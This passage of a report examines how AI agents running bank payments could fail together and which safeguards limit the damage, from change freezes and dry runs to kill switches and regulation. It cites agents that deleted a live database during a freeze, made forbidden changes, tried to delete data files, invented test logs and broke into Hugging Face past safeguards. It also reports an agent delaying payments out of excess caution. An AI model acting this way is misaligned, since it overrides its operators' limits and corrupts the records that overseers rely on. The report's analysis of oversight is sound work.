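They then look at the worst 5 per cent of cases. With a very large number of agents, the loss from individual mistakes averages out to 0.15, but the shared fault is present in three of every five of those cases and adds a loss of 1 each time. The average loss in them is therefore 3/5 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with 0.15 without the shared fault, and adding more agents does not reduce it.

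Faults could also pass from one agent to another, for example when an agent acts on another's output. Let c be the average number of agents that each one is connected to, and q the chance that a fault crosses a connection. Their product, β, is roughly the number of further agents that each affected agent affects. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Above 1, it can reach a share S of all the agents, where

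S = 1 − e^(−βS).

If each agent has ten connections and a fault has a 5 per cent chance of crossing each one, β is 0.5 and the fault affects only a few agents. If the chance rises to 20 per cent, β is 2 and a large outbreak reaches about 80 per cent of all agents. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 20 per cent of the total.

This calculation assumes that connections are random and equally likely to pass on a fault. Public accounts of banks' operations agents do not describe them taking instructions from agents at other banks, so c may currently be close to zero between banks. The threshold probably matters more for agents inside one bank.

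Even if no two agents used the same model, they could still copy one another. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that do this more under stress. Suppose each agent adds 20 per cent of the other agents' average harm to its own on a calm day, and 60 per cent on a stressful one. The average harm is then twice as high on the stressful day.

### Can monitoring reduce irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee make a stronger claim about actions that nobody can undo. If an agent takes such actions at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one during a period T is

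1 − e^(−ΛT).

At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one occurrence over five years is about 39 per cent. They argue that monitoring during operation cannot lower this chance, and that only removing the agent's ability to take the action can.

This conclusion follows almost directly from two assumptions. The first is that the irreversible action takes no time, so nobody can interrupt it. The second is that its rate depends only on what the agent is able to do, so monitoring cannot change it. The paper's simulation does not test the conclusion independently, because it generates the irreversible events without regard to monitoring.

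They acknowledge that the claim fails if an action can still be reversed for some time after it starts. Suppose a bank holds every large batch of payments for ten minutes before sending it for settlement. If a monitor takes three minutes to spot a duplicate batch and two to stop it, the bank keeps its money, but if the monitor takes twelve minutes, the payments have already gone.

Nagaraj and Lee classify a settlement delay or a confirmation step as prevention because the bank builds it into the system beforehand. But holding a duplicate batch for ten minutes only delays it unless a person or program checks it in that time. A check before settlement is therefore prevention under their definition but monitoring in the ordinary sense. A fixed limit, such as a gateway that rejects any payment above £10 million, is more clearly prevention because it works even if nobody notices the mistake.

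A monitor can stop payments only if it examines them before settlement. This check delays payments, so a correct batch that reaches the bank's queue five minutes before the cut-off will miss it.

The paper applies the theory to wholesale payments, the large payments that banks make to one another. A "settlement agent" here is an institution that processes a large share of these payments, much as the Bank of New York did for government bonds. The AI agents are the programs that manage money and payments through that institution. Nagaraj and Lee recommend running automatic checks before settlement, confirming large batches through a separate channel, and withholding some permissions from AI agents. They focus mainly on deliberate attacks and treat an accident as the simpler case, in which nobody chooses the target or the time.

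The paper's examples of irreversible harm are a corrupted settlement ledger, a misdirected batch of final payments and a halt during the settlement window. The halt is a weak example, because the Bank of England still settled every submitted payment on the day of its 2014 outage. Faster detection can shorten a halt and reduce the harm. The receiving bank may also return a misdirected payment.

AI monitors can also share a weakness if a bank builds several of them on the same model. The variance of their average error follows the formula above, with the variance of one monitor's error in place of p(1 − p). If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, averaging five monitors leaves 44 per cent of a single monitor's variance, and averaging fifty leaves 31 per cent. Averaging five independent monitors would leave 20 per cent.

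### Bank runs among copies of one model

Nagaraj and Lee's work is theoretical, but *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) puts groups of agents into simulated financial crises. Its test, called FRAIL, has three games. In the bank run, 15 depositors choose in each of 12 rounds whether to stay or withdraw. The bank pays withdrawals from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal leaves it weaker. In the debt game, eight lenders decide whether to renew loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. In the crowdfunding game, a project starts only if 15 backers pledge a total of at least 14 units.

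The researchers ran each game five times with each of seven models. In each run, one model played every part. The table shows how many of the five runs succeeded when the agents could not communicate or make agreements.

| Model | Bank survived | Borrower repaid everyone | Project started |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-terra | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 | 5 |
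| Qwen | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The bank failed in 77 per cent of runs and the borrower in 83 per cent, although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. Five of the seven models produced the same outcome in all five runs of the bank test. DeepSeek saved the bank in every run but never saved the borrower, so a bank could not rely on one kind of test to choose a safe model.

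The high failure rates partly reflect the design. Fu, Xu and Ren chose conditions in which cooperation would succeed but failure was likely without it. In each round, the agents also reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software used it to draw their action at random. An agent that reports only a 5 per cent chance every round has about a 46 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, so this method could produce a run even if the agents were only mildly cautious.

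The researchers did not mix models within a trial, so the results don't show whether sharing a model made failure more likely. Fifteen different models might also have caused a bank run, because withdrawing early makes sense for anyone who expects others to withdraw. The test had no human participants, so it cannot show whether agents are more prone to panic than human depositors.

The share of banks that failed fell considerably, to 26 per cent, when depositors could form a coalition and commit themselves to staying. The software enforced these commitments, so an agent could not break its promise. With these commitments, Claude Sonnet's banks survived all five runs, but GPT-terra's still failed every time. Paying depositors to stay was less effective, and the bank failed in 46 per cent of those runs.

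The setting in FRAIL is closer to customers' own agents moving deposits than to operations agents repairing software. FRAIL supports the idea that individually sensible decisions can together cause a failure, but its percentages are not forecasts for real banks, as the researchers caution.

### An AI agent managing a bank's payments

The decision to send or hold a payment is closer to a bank's daily operations. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested how an AI agent would make this decision. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international organisation of central banks, published the paper. The researchers gave written scenarios to OpenAI's o3 model through ChatGPT and repeated each one ten times.

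| Scenario | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come next. | Delay both payments | 10 |
| The bank has $10, and payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send $1 and hold $2 until the expected money arrives | 9 |
| The bank must choose how much money to set aside for three periods of payments. | $5 | 8 |

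The agent was very cautious. In the first scenario, it delayed both payments in all ten runs even when the chance of the urgent payment was 0.5 per cent, and in seven runs when it was 0.1 per cent. Aldasoro and Desai see this as evidence of prudent management and suggest that general-purpose models could automate such routine decisions.

Holding back a payment can be prudent for one bank but cause trouble when every bank does it. Suppose 50 banks are in the second scenario, and each is waiting for $2 that another of them owes it. Each agent holds its bank's $2 payment until $2 arrives, so none arrives. If all the banks paid, each would send and receive $2, and its balance would not change. Instead, $100 of payments are delayed until a deadline or a member of staff forces one bank to pay first. A settlement system that offsets queued payments could not help, because the banks have not submitted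 these payments to it.

The agent treated the 90 per cent chance of receiving money as a fact about the outside world. If other banks use the same agent, that chance depends on how the agent itself behaves. Aldasoro and Desai did not test this, since they studied one agent at a time. They recommend research on several agents together and list synchronised behaviour and dependence on a few suppliers among the risks.

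GPT-5 also completed a Google Form of multiple-choice questions about payments without help, and tended to ask for human review of suspicious cases. One such case involved several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million. Filling in the form was the only part of the study in which the agent acted through a tool.

These scenarios differ greatly from the work of a bank's payment desk. The agent had no live payments, no record of past flows and no cut-off time, and the longest scenario had three periods. The models are also more than a year old. Agents might make better decisions in a later test, but better decisions for each bank would not necessarily prevent the deadlock.

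### Why the same model need not produce the same action

Fifty banks that use the same model still have different systems and software, run their batches at different hours and give their agents different permissions. The same model might restart a job at one bank, draft a command for an engineer at another and only read the log at a third. A model that wrongly removes file locks also does no harm at a bank where no file is locked that night.

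Suppose all 50 banks use a model with the same flaw. On an ordinary night, 40 per cent of them meet the condition that triggers it, a quarter of those let the agent act alone, and the controls at half of those fail to stop the mistake. The number of banks affected is

50 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5.

Now suppose it is the end of the month, every bank meets the condition, and all of them have kept a supplier's default setting that lets the agent act alone. If half the banks' controls still fail, the mistake gets through at 25 banks. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the shared calendar and settings.

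Regulation may also slow the spread of agents that deal with other institutions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that in regulated markets a software agent has to pass identity checks, permissioning and a review of outsourcing before it can become a trading partner. It also cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which found that 55 per cent of British financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decisions, but only a small share were fully autonomous. However, the survey is two years old. Some of the regulatory checks also would not apply to an operations agent inside a bank, because it works under the bank's own identity.

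People and ordinary software can also make the same mistake at several banks at once. In April 2025, software at several Indian banks sent repeated status checks to the UPI payment system. Staff trained in the same procedures may choose the same wrong repair, such as rolling back the latest change, a common choice. Replacing these people and scripts with agents would make mistakes more correlated across banks only if the agents were more alike than what they replaced. That is plausible when many banks buy one product, but nobody has shown it.

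Banks could find out whether their agents might fail at the same time by giving them the same simulated incidents and counting how often the wrong actions coincide. Each bank would need to test its agents with its own permissions, instructions and data, because testing the model alone would miss differences that might prevent simultaneous failures.

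## Which safeguards keep an agent's mistake from spreading?

Most safeguards against an agent's mistakes are older than language models, because people and scripts make similar mistakes. Some block a wrong action before it happens, while others limit the damage or help staff repair it. No known public study compares a bank's agents with and without these safeguards. The evidence comes mainly from outages in which a safeguard was missing, so it suggests where each one could have helped but doesn't show how often it would work.

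### Stopping a wrong change before it starts

A change freeze blocks system changes during risky periods. If a bank ties the freeze to its business calendar, an agent cannot change the payroll software on 22 December or restart a payment gateway just before a cut-off, even if it has no information about either deadline. The software that carries out changes has to enforce the freeze, because an agent may not follow an instruction. Replit's agent deleted a live database during a freeze that existed only as an instruction in a conversation.

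Freezing changes on the last three and first two business days of every month blocks releases on about a quarter of all working days. Changes pile up in the meantime, so the first release afterwards is larger and its faults are harder to trace. Urgent security fixes either wait or need an exception. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggested a stopgap in its June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A bank that cannot install a fix at once can use "virtual patching", which intercepts attempts to exploit the flaw without repairing it.

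Narrow permissions limit an agent to the systems and actions its task requires, and expiring permissions end after a set time. An agent fixing a stopped payroll job, for example, might be allowed to restart only that job, and only within the next 30 minutes. This safeguard has better evidence than most. Agents in Incident-Arena made forbidden changes in hundreds of failed runs because their tools allowed it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

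Limiting an agent's permissions may leave it unable to repair an unforeseen fault. If granting an extra permission takes ten minutes, the repair starts ten minutes late. Staff who tire of permission requests may also give the agent broad permissions and leave them in place.

A dry run shows what a change would do without making it, for example by listing the accounts that a job would credit. It can reveal a wrong target or a duplicate payment, but it uses machine time that a late batch may not have. It also misses faults that appear only when the system writes data. A dry run of Mizuho's 2021 migration would not have filled the index that caused the failure unless it had written 700,000 test entries. A full rehearsal on a copy of the system would test for such faults, but the copy has to match the live system. The RBS group had rehearsed its rollback from a slightly different version of the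 software.

### Limiting the damage

In a staged release, a bank applies a change to a small group of accounts or servers first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. A trial on 100 accounts has a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one account in 1,000, while a trial on 3,000 accounts has a 5 per cent chance. Other faults appear only at high volume. The software at the Bank of New York failed at 32,000 transactions, so a trial on a tenth of the traffic would not have revealed the fault. Staged releases also take time and leave two versions running at once, which is dangerous if staff lose track of them, as they did at Knight Capital.

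Rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given time. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warns that an agent may follow one bad action with "a thousand more in 20 seconds", according to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. If those actions were job restarts, a limit of one a minute would prevent almost all of them. But if a bank needed to restart 1,000 jobs after a failure, the same limit would stretch the work to nearly 17 hours. A bank could set a higher limit for recoveries and require a person's approval to use it.

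Idempotent operations can be repeated safely. If every payment keeps a permanent reference and the system refuses to process a reference twice, an agent can restart a payment job without paying anyone twice. This safeguard works even when nobody notices the mistake. After the Bank of England's outage, CLS, the foreign-exchange settlement system, would not have had to sort out duplicates if both it and the banks had kept and checked the original references. The main drawback is that programmers first have to rewrite and retest jobs that may be decades old. Idempotency also doesn't protect against a payment that was wrong the first time.

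Checks before settlement matter because a bank cannot revoke a final payment. Software can compare the number, total value and references of outgoing payments with the original instructions. The FSB draft suggests requiring human approval, or authorisation by two people, above a certain value, and making agents go through a person to reach payment systems. The bank would need to limit the total value of a file as well as individual payments. In the earlier example, the duplicated pension file moved £40 million, although the average payment was only £1,000. These checks also delay correct payments.

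Reconciliation compares two records that ought to agree, such as the bank's ledger and the settlement system's list of payments. It finds a mistake after it has happened, ideally before customers have spent the money. The two records have to be independent, because an agent that updates both can make them agree on the wrong answer. Reconciliation takes longer if nobody has prepared for it, as happened at the Bank of England in 2014. Staff also have to investigate harmless differences, such as a payment that one system records before midnight and the other after.

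### One proposed repair at 02:00

The job in the earlier example, which credits a million salaries of £2,000 each, might stop at 02:00 on payday after crediting 600,000 of them. The agent proposes restarting the job from the beginning. The batch would then need two more hours, which meets its 06:00 deadline. The agent is right if the system has undone the 600,000 credits, but if they are still in people's accounts, the restart will pay the same £1.2 billion again.

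The table shows the same proposal in both situations. For the wrong restart, each row applies if the checks above it have missed the mistake.

| Check | Time | Wrong restart: credits remain | Right restart: credits undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payday freeze | None | Requires an engineer's approval | Requires an engineer's approval |
| Narrow permission | None | Allows a restart of this job only | Allows a restart of this job only |
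| Dry run, compared with the ledger | 15 minutes | Finds 600,000 duplicates and stops the restart | Finds no duplicates at 02:15 |
| Engineer's approval | 25 minutes | Gives the engineer a chance to refuse | Engineer agrees at 02:40 |
| Trial on the first 1,000 accounts | 10 minutes | Limits the duplicates to £2 million | Full run starts at 02:50 |
| Reconciliation | After the run | Finds £1.2 billion too much | Finds that the totals agree |

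With the right restart, the checks delay the batch by 50 minutes, from 04:00 to 04:50, but it still finishes well before the deadline. The dry run is the main safeguard against the wrong restart. Neither the freeze nor the permission blocks it, because restarting a failed job is a legitimate repair even on payday.

A limit on the day's total could still let many duplicate payments through. Suppose the bank sets the limit at £2.1 billion, slightly above the correct payroll of £2 billion. With £1.2 billion already in people's accounts, the restarted job could credit another £900 million before the limit stopped it, and all 450,000 of those credits would be duplicates. An idempotent job would skip the 600,000 people it had already paid and credit the other 400,000.

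If the job instead stops at 03:20, a correct restart with the same checks finishes the batch at 06:10, ten minutes after the deadline. Without the checks, it would finish at 05:20. The bank could save 15 minutes by doing the dry run while the engineer gets to a computer, so the batch would finish at 05:55. The bank has to build this into its procedure beforehand, because an agent that runs the checks one after another will miss the deadline.

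### When is approval worth the wait?

Let w be the chance that a proposed repair is wrong, c the chance that the engineer catches it, H the harm it would do, and D the harm from delaying a right repair. Approval is worthwhile on average when

w × c × H > (1 − w) × D.

Suppose 3 per cent of proposals are wrong, the engineer catches 60 per cent of those, and each would cost the bank £1 million. Requiring approval then prevents an average loss of £18,000 per proposal. Delay counts as a loss only for the 97 per cent of proposals that are correct, so approval is worthwhile if the delay costs less than about £18,600. At 02:00, with hours to spare, the delay does little more than wake an engineer, but ten minutes before a cut-off it could cost the bank far more.

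The engineer's attention matters as much as the deadline. If an agent requests 200 approvals a night and each takes three minutes to read properly, the engineer has ten hours of reading in an eight-hour batch window and will start to skim. If the chance of catching a wrong proposal falls to 10 per cent, requiring approval is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than about £3,100. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that training cannot remove people's tendency to defer to AI.

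Asking for approval of only the ten riskiest actions would take half an hour. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB's final guidance similarly recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. Deciding which actions are risky is difficult when the agent may not know what depends on them.

The FSB draft also suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything unchanged, though the agent may have been right every time. A bank could test whether reviewers are checking the agent's work by occasionally sending them a proposal it knows is wrong, and blocking the action if they approve it.

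Some repairs are needed before anyone could read and approve them. In Huang and colleagues' overload experiment, a repair after ten seconds came too late. A bank could approve a few narrow actions in advance. For example, it could let an agent reverse a setting that the agent changed within the last minute, if staff have tested the reversal. An agent's authority to act alone would then depend on how easily staff could undo the action. Releasing a payment would still need approval, however close the deadline.

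### Why stopping an agent can leave a mess

A kill switch lets staff cut off an agent that is behaving badly. But an agent often makes several changes that only make sense together. For example, an agent repairing a payment gateway might hold outgoing payments, correct a setting, restart the gateway and then release 500 held payments one by one.

If staff stop the agent just after the restart, the gateway looks healthy, but no payments leave the bank. Other banks that were expecting those payments may begin to run short of money. If staff stop the agent while it is releasing payments, only some will have gone out. The agent may also leave behind locked files, temporary permissions and scripts that are still running.

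Meghji told American Banker that switching off an agent mid-payment without a fallback "is its own operational incident". He recommends slowing the agent first, then restricting what it can do, then requiring approval, and stopping it completely only as a last resort. The FSB draft describes kill switches that range from a full shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. The gradual approach lets the agent finish what it started, which is sensible if it is only slow or confused but harmful if it is sending wrong payments.

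Staff need to know exactly how far the agent got before they can finish the work themselves. The agent's tools should therefore record each action before starting it and the result afterwards. In the gateway example, the log might show 310 completed payments, a 311th that started but has no result, and 189 that never started. Staff can release the 189 and check the 311th in the settlement system. If the tools recorded only completed actions, staff might release all 190 remaining payments, paying the 311th twice if it had already gone through.

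| What to record | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|
| The reference for each payment or job, before and after the action | Find the work in doubt |
| The original settings and data | Restore them, if that is still safe |
| Holds, locks, permissions and processes that the agent created | Release, remove or stop them |
| The approver and the information that person saw | Check whether the approval rested on a false report |
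| The agent's stated reasons and its view of whether it succeeded | Find other steps based on the same mistake |

An agent should not be able to write or edit the records of what its tools did, since coding agents have sometimes invented test logs. The agent's stated reasons may also be wrong, so staff should check them against those records.

A fallback also needs people who can do the work by hand. In the cyberattack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, most of the banks that lost their usual connection to Fedwire still sent payments by slower methods, but many struggled. A bank that has relied on agents for years may do worse if its staff have forgotten the manual steps. DIGIT lists this loss of skills among the risks in the FSB's report.

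Many banks might need their fallbacks at once. If a software company warns 50 banks about a flaw in its operations agent, each may sensibly switch the agent off, leaving all 50 to work by hand on the same night. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's paper *Frontier and agentic AI* warns more generally that defensive actions protecting one institution can amplify disruption when many institutions take them.

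### What American banks are doing

Several large and mid-sized American banks set up internal teams to review their agents after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests in July 2026. Reuters described the results in a November report, which Business Standard carried as *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). No bank had suffered a similar incident.

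Four sources said banks were restricting what their agents could access and reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created. Three said banks were separating passwords, activity records and security controls more firmly from their agents, partly so that an agent could not alter the evidence of its actions. Some banks already had these controls and have since tested or extended them.

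A single source supports other measures, including limits on how long an agent can work and how much it can do. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, JPMorgan Chase had planned to use agents in 2026 that run for hours, but its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said longer-running agents were not yet secure enough for corporate use.

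One source told Reuters that banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Reuters does not mention tests for overnight batches or settlement systems, where a failed fallback could do the most harm to other banks, though banks may be testing those too. All the sources are anonymous, and the report does not say how many banks have adopted each measure or how well any of them works.

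One source told Reuters that banks were treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials and limits. The FSB's June draft similarly advised adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed that advice from the final version, CNA reports, because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Giving an agent its own login, as an employee would have, is still useful, but it is dangerous to expect the agent to show an employee's judgement, such as stopping to phone a colleague when a file is locked.

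### Do 72 per cent of banks lack a kill switch?

The headline on American Banker's article overstates how unprepared banks say they are. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, surveyed 230 American banking professionals for the first half of 2026 and asked in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of those surveyed, 34 per cent named kill switches and 38 per cent named reporting AI failures to regulators, which together make 72 per cent.

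The 34 per cent could include banks with good kill switches, since a bank that deserved eight out of ten for them and nine in every other area would still be least prepared there. The figure could also leave out banks that have none, since a bank with no kill switch and even worse failure reporting would appear only in the 38 per cent. The survey counted people rather than banks, so several answers could describe the same bank.

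The result suggests that many bankers see shutdown and reporting as weak points, but it doesn't show how many banks could stop an agent now, or whether they have practised doing so. Chabria argues that a kill switch that a bank has not tested in production "isn't a control". This standard is demanding because testing a kill switch on a live payment system could itself delay payments.

### Binding rules and advice

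The European Union has the clearest binding rules. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. Its rules on computer systems cover changes made by AI agents, although it does not single agents out. Firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes in a controlled way. They must also plan for recovery, reconcile data after an incident and manage the risks from technology suppliers. A European bank would therefore break the law if an agent changed its live payment system without leaving a record, even if nothing went wrong.

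| Source | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Controlled changes, recovery plans and reconciliation | Binding EU law |
| European Central Bank | Plans against AI-enabled attacks; controlled shutdown and restart | Supervisory requests |
| American regulators | Answers about agents' limits, approvals, records and shutdown | Inquiries, with no detailed instructions yet |
| British authorities | Independent recovery systems at the largest banks | Encouragement |
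| FSB | 12 practices for using AI | Voluntary |
| Dubai Financial Services Authority | Possible safeguards and questions for discussion | Research paper |

The ECB, which also supervises the euro area's largest banks, gave lenders in July 2026 until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats, including better backup and recovery, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A source also said supervisors were asking euro-area banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remained at some firms. These requests are not new laws, but they are hard for banks to ignore because they come from their supervisor.

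In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC have been asking banks how they limit agents, approve and track the agents' actions, keep them within their authority and shut them down. The regulators were still gathering information in October, according to the same report. The OCC revised its guidance on models in April but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", American Banker reports. American banks still have a general duty to operate safely, but that guidance does not specify which actions an agent may take alone.

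British authorities are encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery systems, which are entirely separate from a bank's main technology and can take over if that technology is compromised. Khaleej Times reports that such systems are expensive and that the authorities want to work with the industry rather than impose new requirements. A separate system would help after an agent had damaged the main one, provided the agent had no access to the backup and the bank had not already copied the damaged data there.

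The FSB's final practices, published on 15 October 2026, include four on the governance of a whole organisation and eight on particular uses of AI, from selection to monitoring. They link human oversight to a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to the Greek news site Infocom. An agent's capabilities can also change when it receives new tools or prompts, according to the FSB text quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A bank that approved an agent to read logs should therefore assess it again before giving it a restart tool.

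The FSB's practices are voluntary, but supervisors may come to expect them. The law firm Skadden thought the draft was likely to influence how supervisors work (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry body, opposed turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules, but welcomed the FSB's recognition that avoiding AI also carries risks. One such risk is that a bank without operations agents takes longer to find a fault that an agent could have spotted in minutes. That is a stronger reason to let agents diagnose faults than to let them release payments alone.

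The DFSA paper carries the least legal weight, since it states that it is neither regulatory guidance nor the authority's policy. Its most useful idea for settlement is "trusted recovery", which means restoring a service with confidence in its identities, systems, data and transaction records. A payment system that restarts with uncertain balances would not meet that standard.
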